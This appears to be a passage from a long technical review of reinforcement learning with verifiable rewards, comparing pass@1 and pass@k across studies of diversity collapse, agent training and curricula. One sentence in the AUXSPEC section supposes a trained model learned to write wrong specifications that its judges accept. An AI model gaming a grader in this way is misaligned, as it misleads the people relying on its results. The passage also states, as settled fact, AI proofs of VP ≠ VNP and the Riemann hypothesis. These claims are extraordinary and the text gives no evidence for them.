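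If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, pass@256 is also 92%, so 256 attempts would usually solve a problem that hardly ever affects training. Even if the rate stayed at 1% through 20 passes over the training data, there would be a one-in-five chance that the model never wrote a correct response to the problem.

Zhou points out that when every answer in a group is wrong, the harm comes from updates on other problems, which can make the rare correct solution even rarer before the model is ever rewarded for it. The group itself doesn't reinforce the wrong answer.

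This loss doesn't occur at the theoretical optimum. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the success rate rises on every problem where it was between 0 and 1. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) similarly proves that with unlimited samples, every distinct kind of correct solution gains probability. It attributes the collapse to small batches, in which some correct solutions don't appear.

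In Zhou's deliberately simplified account of the end result, training makes the model always solve problems whose starting success rate is above some threshold and always fail those below it. Suppose the threshold is 10% and there are two problems, with success rates of 30% and 5%. Training raises the average pass@1 from 17.5% to 50% and lowers the average pass@64 from 98% to 50%. The first problem gains 70 points on a single attempt but almost nothing over 64 attempts, because the base model was already almost certain to solve it at least once in 64. The second loses only 5 points on a single attempt but 96 points over 64.

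Real training is less abrupt, and Zhou doesn't claim that GRPO must end this way. But Zhou's model predicts that losses should occur on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. In a study of 3,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B no longer solved some of its boundary problems after ordinary GRPO training, and the pattern held across random seeds.

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a related pattern in an Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero run. He grouped the 30 AIME 2025 problems by how often the starting model solved them. Its average success rate was 22.7% on the easy group and 3.8% on the medium group, and it failed the hard problems in all 32 attempts. Most of the improvement came from the easy group. At the end of training, the model still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 attempts. These were test problems, so a lack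 of reward on them can't be the direct cause, but the model probably had the same trouble with similar training problems.

How much training a rare behavior needs depends on how many groups of attempts contain an example of it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this in a small artificial world where an agent has to learn to switch its approach after failing. When the expected number of groups containing a successful switch was below a threshold, reinforcement learning only strengthened the old behavior. Above the threshold, the agent learned to switch and applied this to other rules. With groups of eight attempts, a behavior that succeeds in 1% of attempts would appear on average in about 77 of 1,000 groups, while one that succeeds in 0.01% would appear in fewer than one. The threshold may not carry over to large language models, since the experiment covers only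 one kind of behavior.

### One success in eight already saturates pass@256

Problems that do produce correct responses dominate training, but at large $k$ their pass@k has almost no room to improve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, call further training on these problems "overtraining". For a small increase in $p$, pass@k grows at the rate

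$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 256$, the derivative of pass@$k$ with respect to the success rate $p$ is 256 at $p = 0$ but only about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ at $p = 1/8$. One success in a group of eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1/8, at which pass@256 is already within $10^{-14}$ of 1.

The true rate could be lower than 1/8, because the one success may have been lucky. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, one success in eight attempts implies an average pass@256 of 99.9%. The figure would be lower for a set of very hard problems, where most rates are close to zero.

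A group with no successes is much less informative. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem has a pass@256 of 90%, eight attempts at it would still all fail 93% of the time. The problems with no successes therefore include many that the model can solve, as well as those it can't.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Their main run used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. The share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. The next table gives the average results on two harder test sets, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

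| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs raised pass@1 by almost 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The remaining fifteen lowered pass@256 by about the same amount again but raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points. Over those fifteen epochs, success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%. The choice of algorithm made little difference on MATH-500, where pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 92.0% with REINFORCE and to 93.0% with GRPO.

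Saturation explains why the later updates didn't raise pass@256, but not why it fell. Making a model more reliable on a problem it can already solve doesn't lower pass@256 on that problem, so the losses must come from other problems.

To find out which updates were responsible, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model that learned only from problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's when the model learned only from problems with no successes. It fell when the model learned only from problems with more successes, and tended to fall further the more often the model solved them.

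GRPO could not have produced this improvement, because it learns nothing from a group of responses that are all wrong. In this experiment, every wrong response had a reward of −1, so training made those responses less likely and shifted their probability to others, some of which were correct. The team ran each version only once, on one training set, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The same team also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Chen and colleagues therefore reject Yue and colleagues' inference that a falling average shows the model has learned nothing new.

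Chance may explain some of these newly solved problems, as *Phantom Gains* warns. If a problem has one success across both sets of 256 attempts, an unchanged model is as likely to produce it in the second set as in the first. Five successes, all in the second set, would be much better evidence that the model changed, since an unchanged model would produce that split only 3% of the time.

### How training on one problem changes another

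Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for the effect of one problem on another. Suppose the model takes a small training step on response $y$ to problem $x$. The log-probability of a response $y'$ to a different problem $x'$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\,K\,A,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage of $y$. The factor $K$ is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. It is positive if the weight changes that make $y$ more likely also make $y'$ more likely, and negative if they make $y'$ less likely.

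Training on a correct response to one problem can therefore make a correct response to another problem more or less likely. Training on a wrong response can also make it less likely. If the model tries small cases on one problem and gets the wrong answer, the negative advantage may make it less likely to try small cases on another problem where that would have worked.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. The team also tracked how training changed the probabilities of a fixed set of responses from the base model. As training continued, each update had a larger effect on responses outside its own batch, and the base model's correct solutions became less likely.

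Part of that decline is unavoidable. No model can give the base model's samples a higher average log-probability than the base model does, so any training that changes the distribution lowers the average. For the correct samples alone, a higher success rate can offset the decline, but the base model's particular solutions to a problem can still become less likely even as the model solves the problem more often. Nguyen and colleagues' more persuasive finding is that pairs of checkpoints with more interference also had larger drops in pass@128. This is still a correlation, and both changes could reflect how far the model has moved.

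Nguyen and colleagues call the outcome "winner-take-all". Most of the rewarded responses come from problems that the base model often solves, so the methods that work on those problems become more common on all problems, including those that need a different method. The team reports that neither clipping nor the usual KL penalty prevents this.

A similar process can favor one correct solution over another on the same problem. Suppose the model kept a separate score for each possible solution and converted the scores into probabilities with a softmax. On average, a training step would then raise a correct solution's score in proportion to $q(1-p)$, where $q$ is that solution's probability and $p$ is the total probability of all correct solutions. If one correct solution has a 30% probability and another has 3%, the first one's score would rise ten times as much, even though both earn the same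 reward. This may partly explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' models settled on one of two equally rewarded answers.

### Does every gain have a price?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that losses on some problems are a necessary cost of raising pass@1. The argument treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies. The model picks strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, whatever the problem is, and that strategy solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$. The chance of solving $x$ in one attempt is therefore

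$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}.$$

Averaging $q_{xj}$ over all problems gives the strategy's overall success rate, $f_j$. In an idealized form of training, the weights after training time $\tau$ are

$$w_j(\tau) = \frac{w_j(0)\,e^{\tau f_j}}{\sum_\ell w_\ell(0)\,e^{\tau f_\ell}}.$$

Liu calls this an exponential tilt. It has the same form as the RLHF optimum, which reweights responses to one prompt, but it reweights strategies that the model uses on every problem.

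Suppose a model uses algebra in half of its attempts and exhaustive search in the other half. On 80% of the problems, algebra works 90% of the time and search never works. On the other 20%, search works half the time and algebra never works. Across all problems, algebra succeeds in 72% of the attempts that use it, and search succeeds in 10%.

| Training time τ | Share of attempts using search | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
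|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 69% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 72% | 81% |

The first half of training raises pass@1 by 28 points and lowers pass@64 by 5. The second half raises pass@1 by about 3 points and lowers pass@64 by 14. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' results, most of the benefit comes early and the losses continue. At $\tau = 5$, the base model overtakes the trained one by the fourth attempt, with 86% against 82%.

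Liu's main theorem applies when each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Because the strategies' weights add up to 1, raising one strategy's weight means lowering another's, which reduces the chance of solving the problems that only the second strategy can solve. Every increase in pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

Liu also gives the exact condition for when such a cost is unavoidable. It must be possible to assign each problem a positive price so that every strategy earns the same total:

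$$\sum_x y_x\,q_{xj} = \mu \quad\text{for every strategy } j,$$

where $y_x$ is the price of problem $x$. In the example, one algebra problem could have a price of 5 and one search problem a price of 9. Algebra then earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and search earns $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$. Any mixture of the two also earns 4.5, so the model can do better on one kind of problem only by doing worse on the other.

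Even if each strategy is the best at some problem, shifting weight between strategies doesn't have to lower success on any problem. In Liu's counterexample, one specialist solves the first problem every time and the second 90% of the time, and another does the reverse. Both solve a third problem half the time. A generalist solves each of the first two problems 96% of the time and the third every time. Moving weight from the specialists to the generalist in the right proportions raises success on the second and third problems and leaves the first unchanged.

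An unavoidable loss on one problem does not necessarily lower pass@k on the whole benchmark. To show that the benchmark score falls, Liu also assumes that the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success rates. Under this added assumption, the base model always overtakes the trained one at some large $k$. The two pass@k curves cross at most once if training keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty, but they can cross several times if it doesn't.

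Liu's conclusion that reinforcement can't extend what a model is able to solve follows from assuming that training leaves the strategies and their success rates fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out training adding a new strategy or improving an old one. For example, if training raised algebra's success rate from 90% to 100% on the problems it suits, pass@1 would rise from 41% to 45% with no loss on any problem.

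A real model's choice of strategy also depends on the problem, whereas the model in the example uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. If it learned to use algebra where algebra works and search where search works, pass@1 would rise to 82% and every problem would become easier.

Liu proves that if each problem had its own weights and training followed the exact gradient, the success rate would never fall on any problem. Any drop therefore depends on how much the model shares weights between problems. Liu tested the theorem on thousands of simulated cases but did not train any language models. Nguyen and colleagues' measurements suggest that real models share enough to cause drops. But in Cheng and colleagues' results on BoxNet, pass@1 and pass@1024 both rose, so the two don't always move in opposite directions.

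### What pass@1 rewards

The training objective also favors concentration directly. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer, so that pass@1 is $q(a^*)$. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits pass@1 into two halves, which written out in full are

$$\text{pass@}1 = \tfrac12\Big[2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big] + \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The bracket is a version of the Brier score, a quadratic measure of accuracy often used to grade weather forecasts. On average, a forecaster gets the best Brier score by giving each outcome its true probability. The last sum is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

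Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is correct, but on problems of this kind the first is correct 60% of the time. The model maximizes the Brier half alone by giving the first answer in 60% of its samples, but it maximizes the sum of both halves by giving the first answer every time. Giving only the first answer raises pass@1 from 52% to 60% but lowers pass@64 from almost 100% to 60%. *SanSi* (2026) states that a reward of 0 or 1 trains the model's answer but not its probability.

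Under the identity, samples can agree more without pass@1 rising. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each. The Brier half is then 0.22 and the agreement half is 0.08, which add up to a pass@1 of 0.30. If the seven wrong answers merge into one with a probability of 70%, the halves become 0.01 and 0.29. This merge would make a majority vote go from right to wrong, but pass@1 is still 0.30 because the bonus for agreeing on a wrong answer exactly cancels the penalty in the Brier half.

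Fan also divides single-attempt errors into four layers. Lowering the temperature would remove the first layer, and majority voting would remove the second. The third consists of errors on problems where the model sometimes answers correctly but gives another answer more often. The fourth consists of errors on problems where the correct answer never appears among the samples. GRPO reduced errors almost entirely in the first two layers, while the third grew and the fourth didn't change.

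The fourth layer did not change, so the ceiling did not fall at the number of samples Fan drew. But the model became less likely to give correct answers that were already in the minority, and if that continued, some of them would eventually stop appearing.

On a training problem, GRPO never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage. A wrong answer could still become more common on unfamiliar problems if training generally shifts probability toward the model's most common answers. Suppose that on each of two new problems, the model gives one answer 60% of the time and four others 10% of the time each. The common answer is correct on the first problem, and one of the rare answers is correct on the second. If training has the effect of squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, the common answer rises to 90% and each rare one falls to 2.5%. Average pass@1 then rises from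 35% to 46%, while average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 90%.

General sharpening can't be the only cause, though, since a higher temperature undid little of the damage in Yue and colleagues' tests.

### The entropy law

Developers often monitor entropy, which measures how spread out a model's choices are, and it usually falls during RLVR. In 2025, Cui and colleagues reported an empirical law that relates it to performance:

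$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $H$ is the entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the training run. According to this law, the reward can't rise above $b - a$, because the entropy can't fall below zero. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, reducing the entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the success rate from 43% to 54%, and reducing it from 0.5 to zero raises it only to 60%.

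Liu shows that the exponential tilt can produce the same curve. Suppose the model starts with equal weights on many strategies, whose success rates are evenly spread below a maximum of $b$. After the tilt, the gap between a strategy's success rate and $b$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\tau$. The entropy of that distribution is $\log(1/\tau)$ plus a constant, so the average gap is proportional to $e^{H}$, as in the law. The exponent changes if the success rates are spread differently, and entropy can rise at first if the best strategies start with little weight. The derivation explains the shape of the curve only by analogy, because Liu's $H$ measures the spread over strategies, whereas Cui and colleagues measured the spread over next tokens.

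The law relates entropy to average reward, not to pass@k, and a fall in entropy doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the entropy of the responses to a problem into three parts:

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+\,H(Y|R=1) + p_-\,H(Y|R=0).$$

Here $R$ is the 0-or-1 outcome of a single response, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of success and failure. The first term is the uncertainty about whether a response will succeed. The others measure variety among correct responses and among wrong ones.

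Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using four equally common solutions, and fails the other half in 16 equally common ways. Its entropy is $1 + 0.5\times 2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$ bits. Training could lower this to 2 bits by removing all the failures and keeping all four solutions, or by leaving the success rate at 50% and keeping only one solution and four kinds of failure. A developer who tracked only entropy could not tell these two results apart.

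## Where reinforcement learning also raises success over many attempts

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@k at every k tested when a language model works as an agent, calling tools and reacting to the results over many turns. The trained model's individual decisions are not clearly better, but it recovers from mistakes more often. On a long task, this can raise the success rate from one in tens of thousands of attempts to one in thirteen. Reinforcement learning has also raised the ceiling on some single-reply tasks that the starting model rarely got right.

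### Attempts and turns

An agent can be given more attempts at a task or more turns within each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in Pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most $T$ turns.

More attempts can't always make up for too few turns. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent with a search tool has to look up the film first and then the director. If it can search only once per attempt, it can't look up the director, no matter how many attempts it makes.

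Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 search questions, half of which needed two linked searches. On 100 new linked questions, the trained model succeeded in 33.5% of single attempts, compared with 36.3% for the starting model. With 64 attempts per question, each of up to five turns, it solved 81 questions and the starting model solved 77. These results suggest that training gave up a little reliability for a higher ceiling, though the higher ceiling could be due to chance. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if training had made no difference.

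The difference between GRPO and SFT is better supported. The SFT model, a copy of the starting model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the linked test questions. The GRPO model solved nine that the SFT model missed and missed one that the SFT model solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Over 64 attempts at a question, the SFT model tried about 15 different sequences of searches, while the starting model tried 40 and the GRPO model 46.

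*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of task. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. In InterCode-SQL, it queries a database; in BFCL, it calls software tools; and in FrozenLake, it must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. The reward depended only on whether the whole attempt succeeded.

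The trained models stayed ahead of their starting models at every number of attempts up to 128. The result also held with two other training algorithms, with two other starting models on one task each, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Base models often overtake trained ones within 128 attempts on mathematics, so testing up to 128 could have revealed a similar crossover here, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

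The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows Qwen3-4B's pass@8 in percent, at a quarter of the usual turn limit and then at the full limit.

| Task (full turn limit) | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 → 61.6 | 28.7 → 72.4 | 37.6 → 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 → 48.3 | 29.2 → 59.0 | 38.1 → 61.2 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 → 26.4 | 2.5 → 30.2 | 8.5 → 30.8 |
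| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 → 33.5 | 23.1 → 46.0 | 28.9 → 47.5 |

With the full turn limit, ordinary GRPO training helped on every task. With a quarter of that limit, the trained model tied with the starting model on one task and did worse on the other three. On DeepCoder-MT, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 11 points lower than the starting model. Some FrozenLake grids and tool tasks can't be finished within the short limit, but a program or database query can be right on the first submission, so impossible tasks don't explain the result.

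The last column shows Zhu and colleagues' BudgetMix variant. For each group of attempts, it picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns and tells the model the limit. Models trained this way beat the starting model even with few turns, and lost no performance with many. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from training with a single generous limit, under which slow and fast successes get the same reward.

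### Recovering from mistakes

To compare single decisions, Zhu and colleagues collected situations from the middle of attempts, half by the starting Qwen3-4B and half by its GRPO-trained version. Each model proposed 16 next actions in every situation, and the researchers averaged the quality of those actions. For FrozenLake, they calculated each move's exact value, assuming perfect play afterward. For DeepCoder-MT, they ran each proposed program and counted the tests it passed.

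The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward per attempt rose by 0.33, while the average quality per step fell by 0.10.

After a mistake, the comparison reversed, and the trained model did better than the starting model. The team created the mistakes artificially, by making a random move away from the goal or having a small language model damage a program. The trained model then chose the better next action in 67.3% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 65.7% on FrozenLake. It also went on to succeed more often, at 38.5% compared with 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT and 51.3% compared with 38.6% on FrozenLake. Artificial mistakes may differ from agents' real ones, but a smaller test on BFCL used 191 failed tool calls from the models' own attempts. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them with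 its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

These measures may undervalue some of the trained model's steps. A program that passes few tests can still reveal what is wrong, and FrozenLake's measure treats a detour around a hole as a poor move even though it makes sense for an agent that sometimes missteps. But the trained model also does poorly under short turn limits, as one would expect if its early steps really were no better.

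### How fifty steps compound

Suppose a task takes fifty steps and one wrong step ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.8 completes the task with probability $0.8^{50}$, about 1.4 in 100,000, and its pass@256 is about 0.4%. If training raises the probability per step to 0.95, the agent completes the task 7.7% of the time, and its pass@256 is almost 1. Making each step more reliable therefore raises the ceiling at any practical k. The argument that every gain involves a tradeoff doesn't apply here, because it assumes that training leaves each strategy's success rate unchanged.

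This seems to conflict with the finding that single steps don't improve, but better recovery has the same effect. If an agent chooses correctly with probability $s$ and recovers from a wrong choice with probability $r$, it gets past each step with probability

$$s + (1-s)\,r.$$

If an agent still makes a mistake on 20% of steps but recovers from three-quarters of its mistakes, it gets past each step with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.95$.

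Recovering from mistakes also uses up turns, which would explain why the advantage disappears under a short limit. This agent makes about ten mistakes in fifty steps, and each recovery takes at least one extra turn. If the limit is exactly fifty turns, only an attempt with no mistakes can finish, so the success rate is back to 1.4 in 100,000. If training has also lowered the chance of a correct first choice to 0.78, the rate falls to 0.4 in 100,000, and the trained agent does worse than the original agent.

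In practice, steps depend on one another. An agent that misreads the task at the start may get every later step wrong, and being more careful at each step won't help. Compounding is therefore weaker than in the example.

Zhu and colleagues offer a likelihood analysis as further support. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But across the full responses in a successful attempt by the trained model, the trained model gave the text a probability about $e^{228}$, or $10^{99}$, times as high as the starting model did. This ratio greatly overstates the gap in ability, because it depends on the exact wording of every response, and an agent can do the same thing with many different wordings. Any model also tends to give its own text a higher probability than another model does.

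A written solution to a mathematics problem also has many steps, so compounding should raise the ceiling there too. But unlike a model writing out a solution, an agent gets feedback from its environment when something has gone wrong, such as a failed test. Base models also already solve most problems on the usual mathematics benchmarks within a few hundred attempts, so training can lower that success rate much more than it can raise it.

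### Search and formal specifications

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, describes search agents built from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. One version trained for three rounds on questions that require a report drawing on many biomedical papers. A report's score is the share of expected facts it contains. After training, the average score for a single attempt equaled the starting model's best score in eight attempts (max@8), and the best of two attempts exceeded the starting model's best of sixteen.

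The researchers conclude that the trained agent solves in two attempts problems that the starting model can't solve in sixteen. Their measure, the average best score, doesn't quite show this, because it can also rise if the agent writes slightly fuller reports on every question. Sixteen attempts is also too few to establish a ceiling.

They also tracked individual questions for a second agent, trained to identify a person or thing from a list of clues. After training, the agent solved at least once 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, although the team had left these questions out of the training data. Some of these successes would have happened without training. If the starting model could solve such a question 3% of the time, it would have a 39% chance of solving it at least once in another 16 attempts. The losses are more informative. Of the questions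 that the starting model had always solved, the trained agent no longer solved 6.4% every time, but it still solved each of them at least once.

This second agent also provides good evidence that one improved skill can lift a whole attempt. When its search history gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. The researchers tried every combination of old and new models for the two jobs:

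| Model that searches | Summaries by the starting model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement came from better summaries. If the agent leaves a fact out of a summary, it can't use that fact in any later step unless it finds it again, so slightly better summaries can determine whether a long search succeeds.

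Training does not have to make agents slower. In the clue-based training data, the typical attempt took 50 steps with the starting model and 20 with an agent after one round of training, although the two sets contain different questions. The later agents could therefore get more done in a limited number of turns, unlike those in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

The largest well-measured gain at high k comes from a task with a single reply. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications (precise statements of what a program must do) in the proof language Lean. They trained Qwen3.8-27B with supervised fine-tuning on 19,492 examples, then with reinforcement learning. On 300 test problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%.

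With 256 attempts, the reinforcement-learning model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The reinforcement-learning model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed and missed only one that the starting model solved, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With only eight attempts, it solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256.

The starting model was still improving at 256 attempts, however. The gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, and the starting model's last three doublings added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points to its success rate. If each further doubling added two-thirds as much as the one before, its success rate would level off at about 91%. This rough extrapolation suggests that some of the gap would last well beyond 256 attempts. The comparison also doesn't include the original base model, since the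 starting model had already been through SFT.

The acceptance check, which combines tests with language models' judgments, is imperfect. Experts read 100 specifications it had accepted from the trained models and confirmed 90. Such errors could favor either model. The trained model may have learned to write specifications that the judging models accept even when they are wrong, while the starting model made many more attempts at the hard problems and so had more chances for a wrong one to be accepted.

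Two features of the task may account for the gain. A specification fails if any line of it doesn't compile, so small improvements in each line compound, as they do over an agent's turns. Across all the training tasks, which also included writing programs and repairing failed attempts, compilation failures fell from 49.0% of attempts early in training to 15.5% at the end. The reward also gave partial credit. For example, an attempt that didn't compile scored 0.1, and one that compiled but failed its tests scored 0.2. When the task was to write a specification, about 37% of the groups of attempts contained no acceptable one, so the model would have learned nothing from them under a reward of 0 or 1. With partial credit, 87.9% of those groups still had differences in score that the model could learn from. These percentages come from rescoring the same training attempts, so they show that partial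 credit gave the model more to learn from, but not how much it raised the ceiling.

The team also trained the model to repair its own failed attempts using error messages. On a separate set of programming contest problems, it solved 61.3% with 16 independent attempts and 82.7% when it could revise its work up to 16 times using feedback. The agents also did better when they could correct a mistake than when they had to start over.

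### Longer training and a little teaching

Most experiments that find a crossover train for a few hundred steps. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for much longer. It reports that the ceiling rose, mainly on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as puzzles with grids of letters. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the same starting model, limited how far it could drift from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. It also reports its largest improvement on logic puzzles, 54.8% compared with 14.7% in mathematics, but these are gains in average scores, which don't show whether the ceiling rose.

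Researchers disagree about what ProRL found. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, argues that RLVR can't take a model beyond the limits of its base. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Cheng and colleagues' results support the link with weak starting models, since pass@1024 rose on a task that their model had rarely solved. But their run lasted only 200 steps, so very long training isn't always necessary.

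A small amount of outside help may be enough to raise a model's ceiling in mathematics. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three training rounds, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solved. It then imitated a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these before ordinary GRPO training on problems in a selected range of difficulty.

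Averaged over the five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The difference was clearest for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, where the starting model reached 73.6%, ordinary RLVR 55.4% and the curriculum method 88.0%. In total, the starting models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

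The number of attempts is large enough to compare with earlier crossovers, but reinforcement learning alone doesn't account for the gain. The teacher's solutions supplied something the models had not found on their own, as distillation does, though with only a few dozen examples, far fewer than distillation normally uses.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues don't state a limit on response length. If the model often reached such a limit or gave its answer in the wrong format, learning to finish its responses and format its answers correctly would raise pass@256 without any improvement in mathematics.

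### New ability, or an old one made much likelier?

Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of ability as solving a problem after training that the starting model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. No experiment can establish this. Cai and colleagues calculate that even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Since a model gives almost every response some tiny probability, its abilities could never expand under this definition.

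In the fifty-step example, both agents would almost certainly succeed at least once in a million attempts, so by the strict definition, training added no new ability. But the original agent would need about 49,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, which could take more than two million turns. For someone limited to 256 attempts, the original agent effectively can't do the task.

How often a solution appears still matters for training, because a GRPO run will hardly ever sample one that appears once in 100,000 attempts.

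The best evidence for a new ability comes from a puzzle designed to be unfamiliar. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted an old computer game about sorting robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it, so no solutions in that language could have been in the training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed all 100 test puzzles of one type, even with 128 attempts at each. That many failures would have been very unlikely if its average success rate had been higher than about one in 4,000.

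Ordinary GRPO training failed because no attempt earned a reward. The team therefore began by giving credit for each test that a program passed. This brought the share of complete solutions to somewhere below 1%, and the team then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose steeply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

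A rise from less than one in 4,000 to near certainty is hard to call sharpening in any useful sense, though the model may well have assembled the method from programming skills it already had. The success is also narrow, because the puzzles all require the same kind of program with a different color pattern, so one method solves them all. In a separate set of simulation problems, Sun and colleagues found that training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of known skills, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

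Tuned systems have had their most striking successes in research mathematics. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, in November 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of AI, appeared the same month. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong author djbinder (2026), counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The systems behind such results can combine reinforcement learning with search, teams of agents and human guidance, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. They do show that the crossovers measured in small models do not limit what tuned systems can achieve.

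## Training and sampling methods that try to keep both

Training a model directly for success over many attempts can raise its ceiling but make it succeed less often on the first attempt. Other methods adjust preference tuning, RLVR or sampling to keep more variety without losing as much accuracy. Most lower pass@1 slightly and raise pass@k. A few seem to improve both, but researchers have tested those only on models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

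### Training for pass@k

Ordinary RLVR maximizes the average success rate $p$, while pass@k training maximizes the average of $1-(1-p)^k$. The simplest version draws $k$ responses to a problem and gives all of them a reward of 1 if any is correct. Training is noisy because wrong responses earn the reward whenever they share a group with a correct one. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derived a less noisy estimate in *Pass@k Policy Optimization*, and *Pass@k Training* (2025) studied how this kind of objective balances exploring new solutions against exploiting known ones.

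By the chain rule, the gradient for one problem is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

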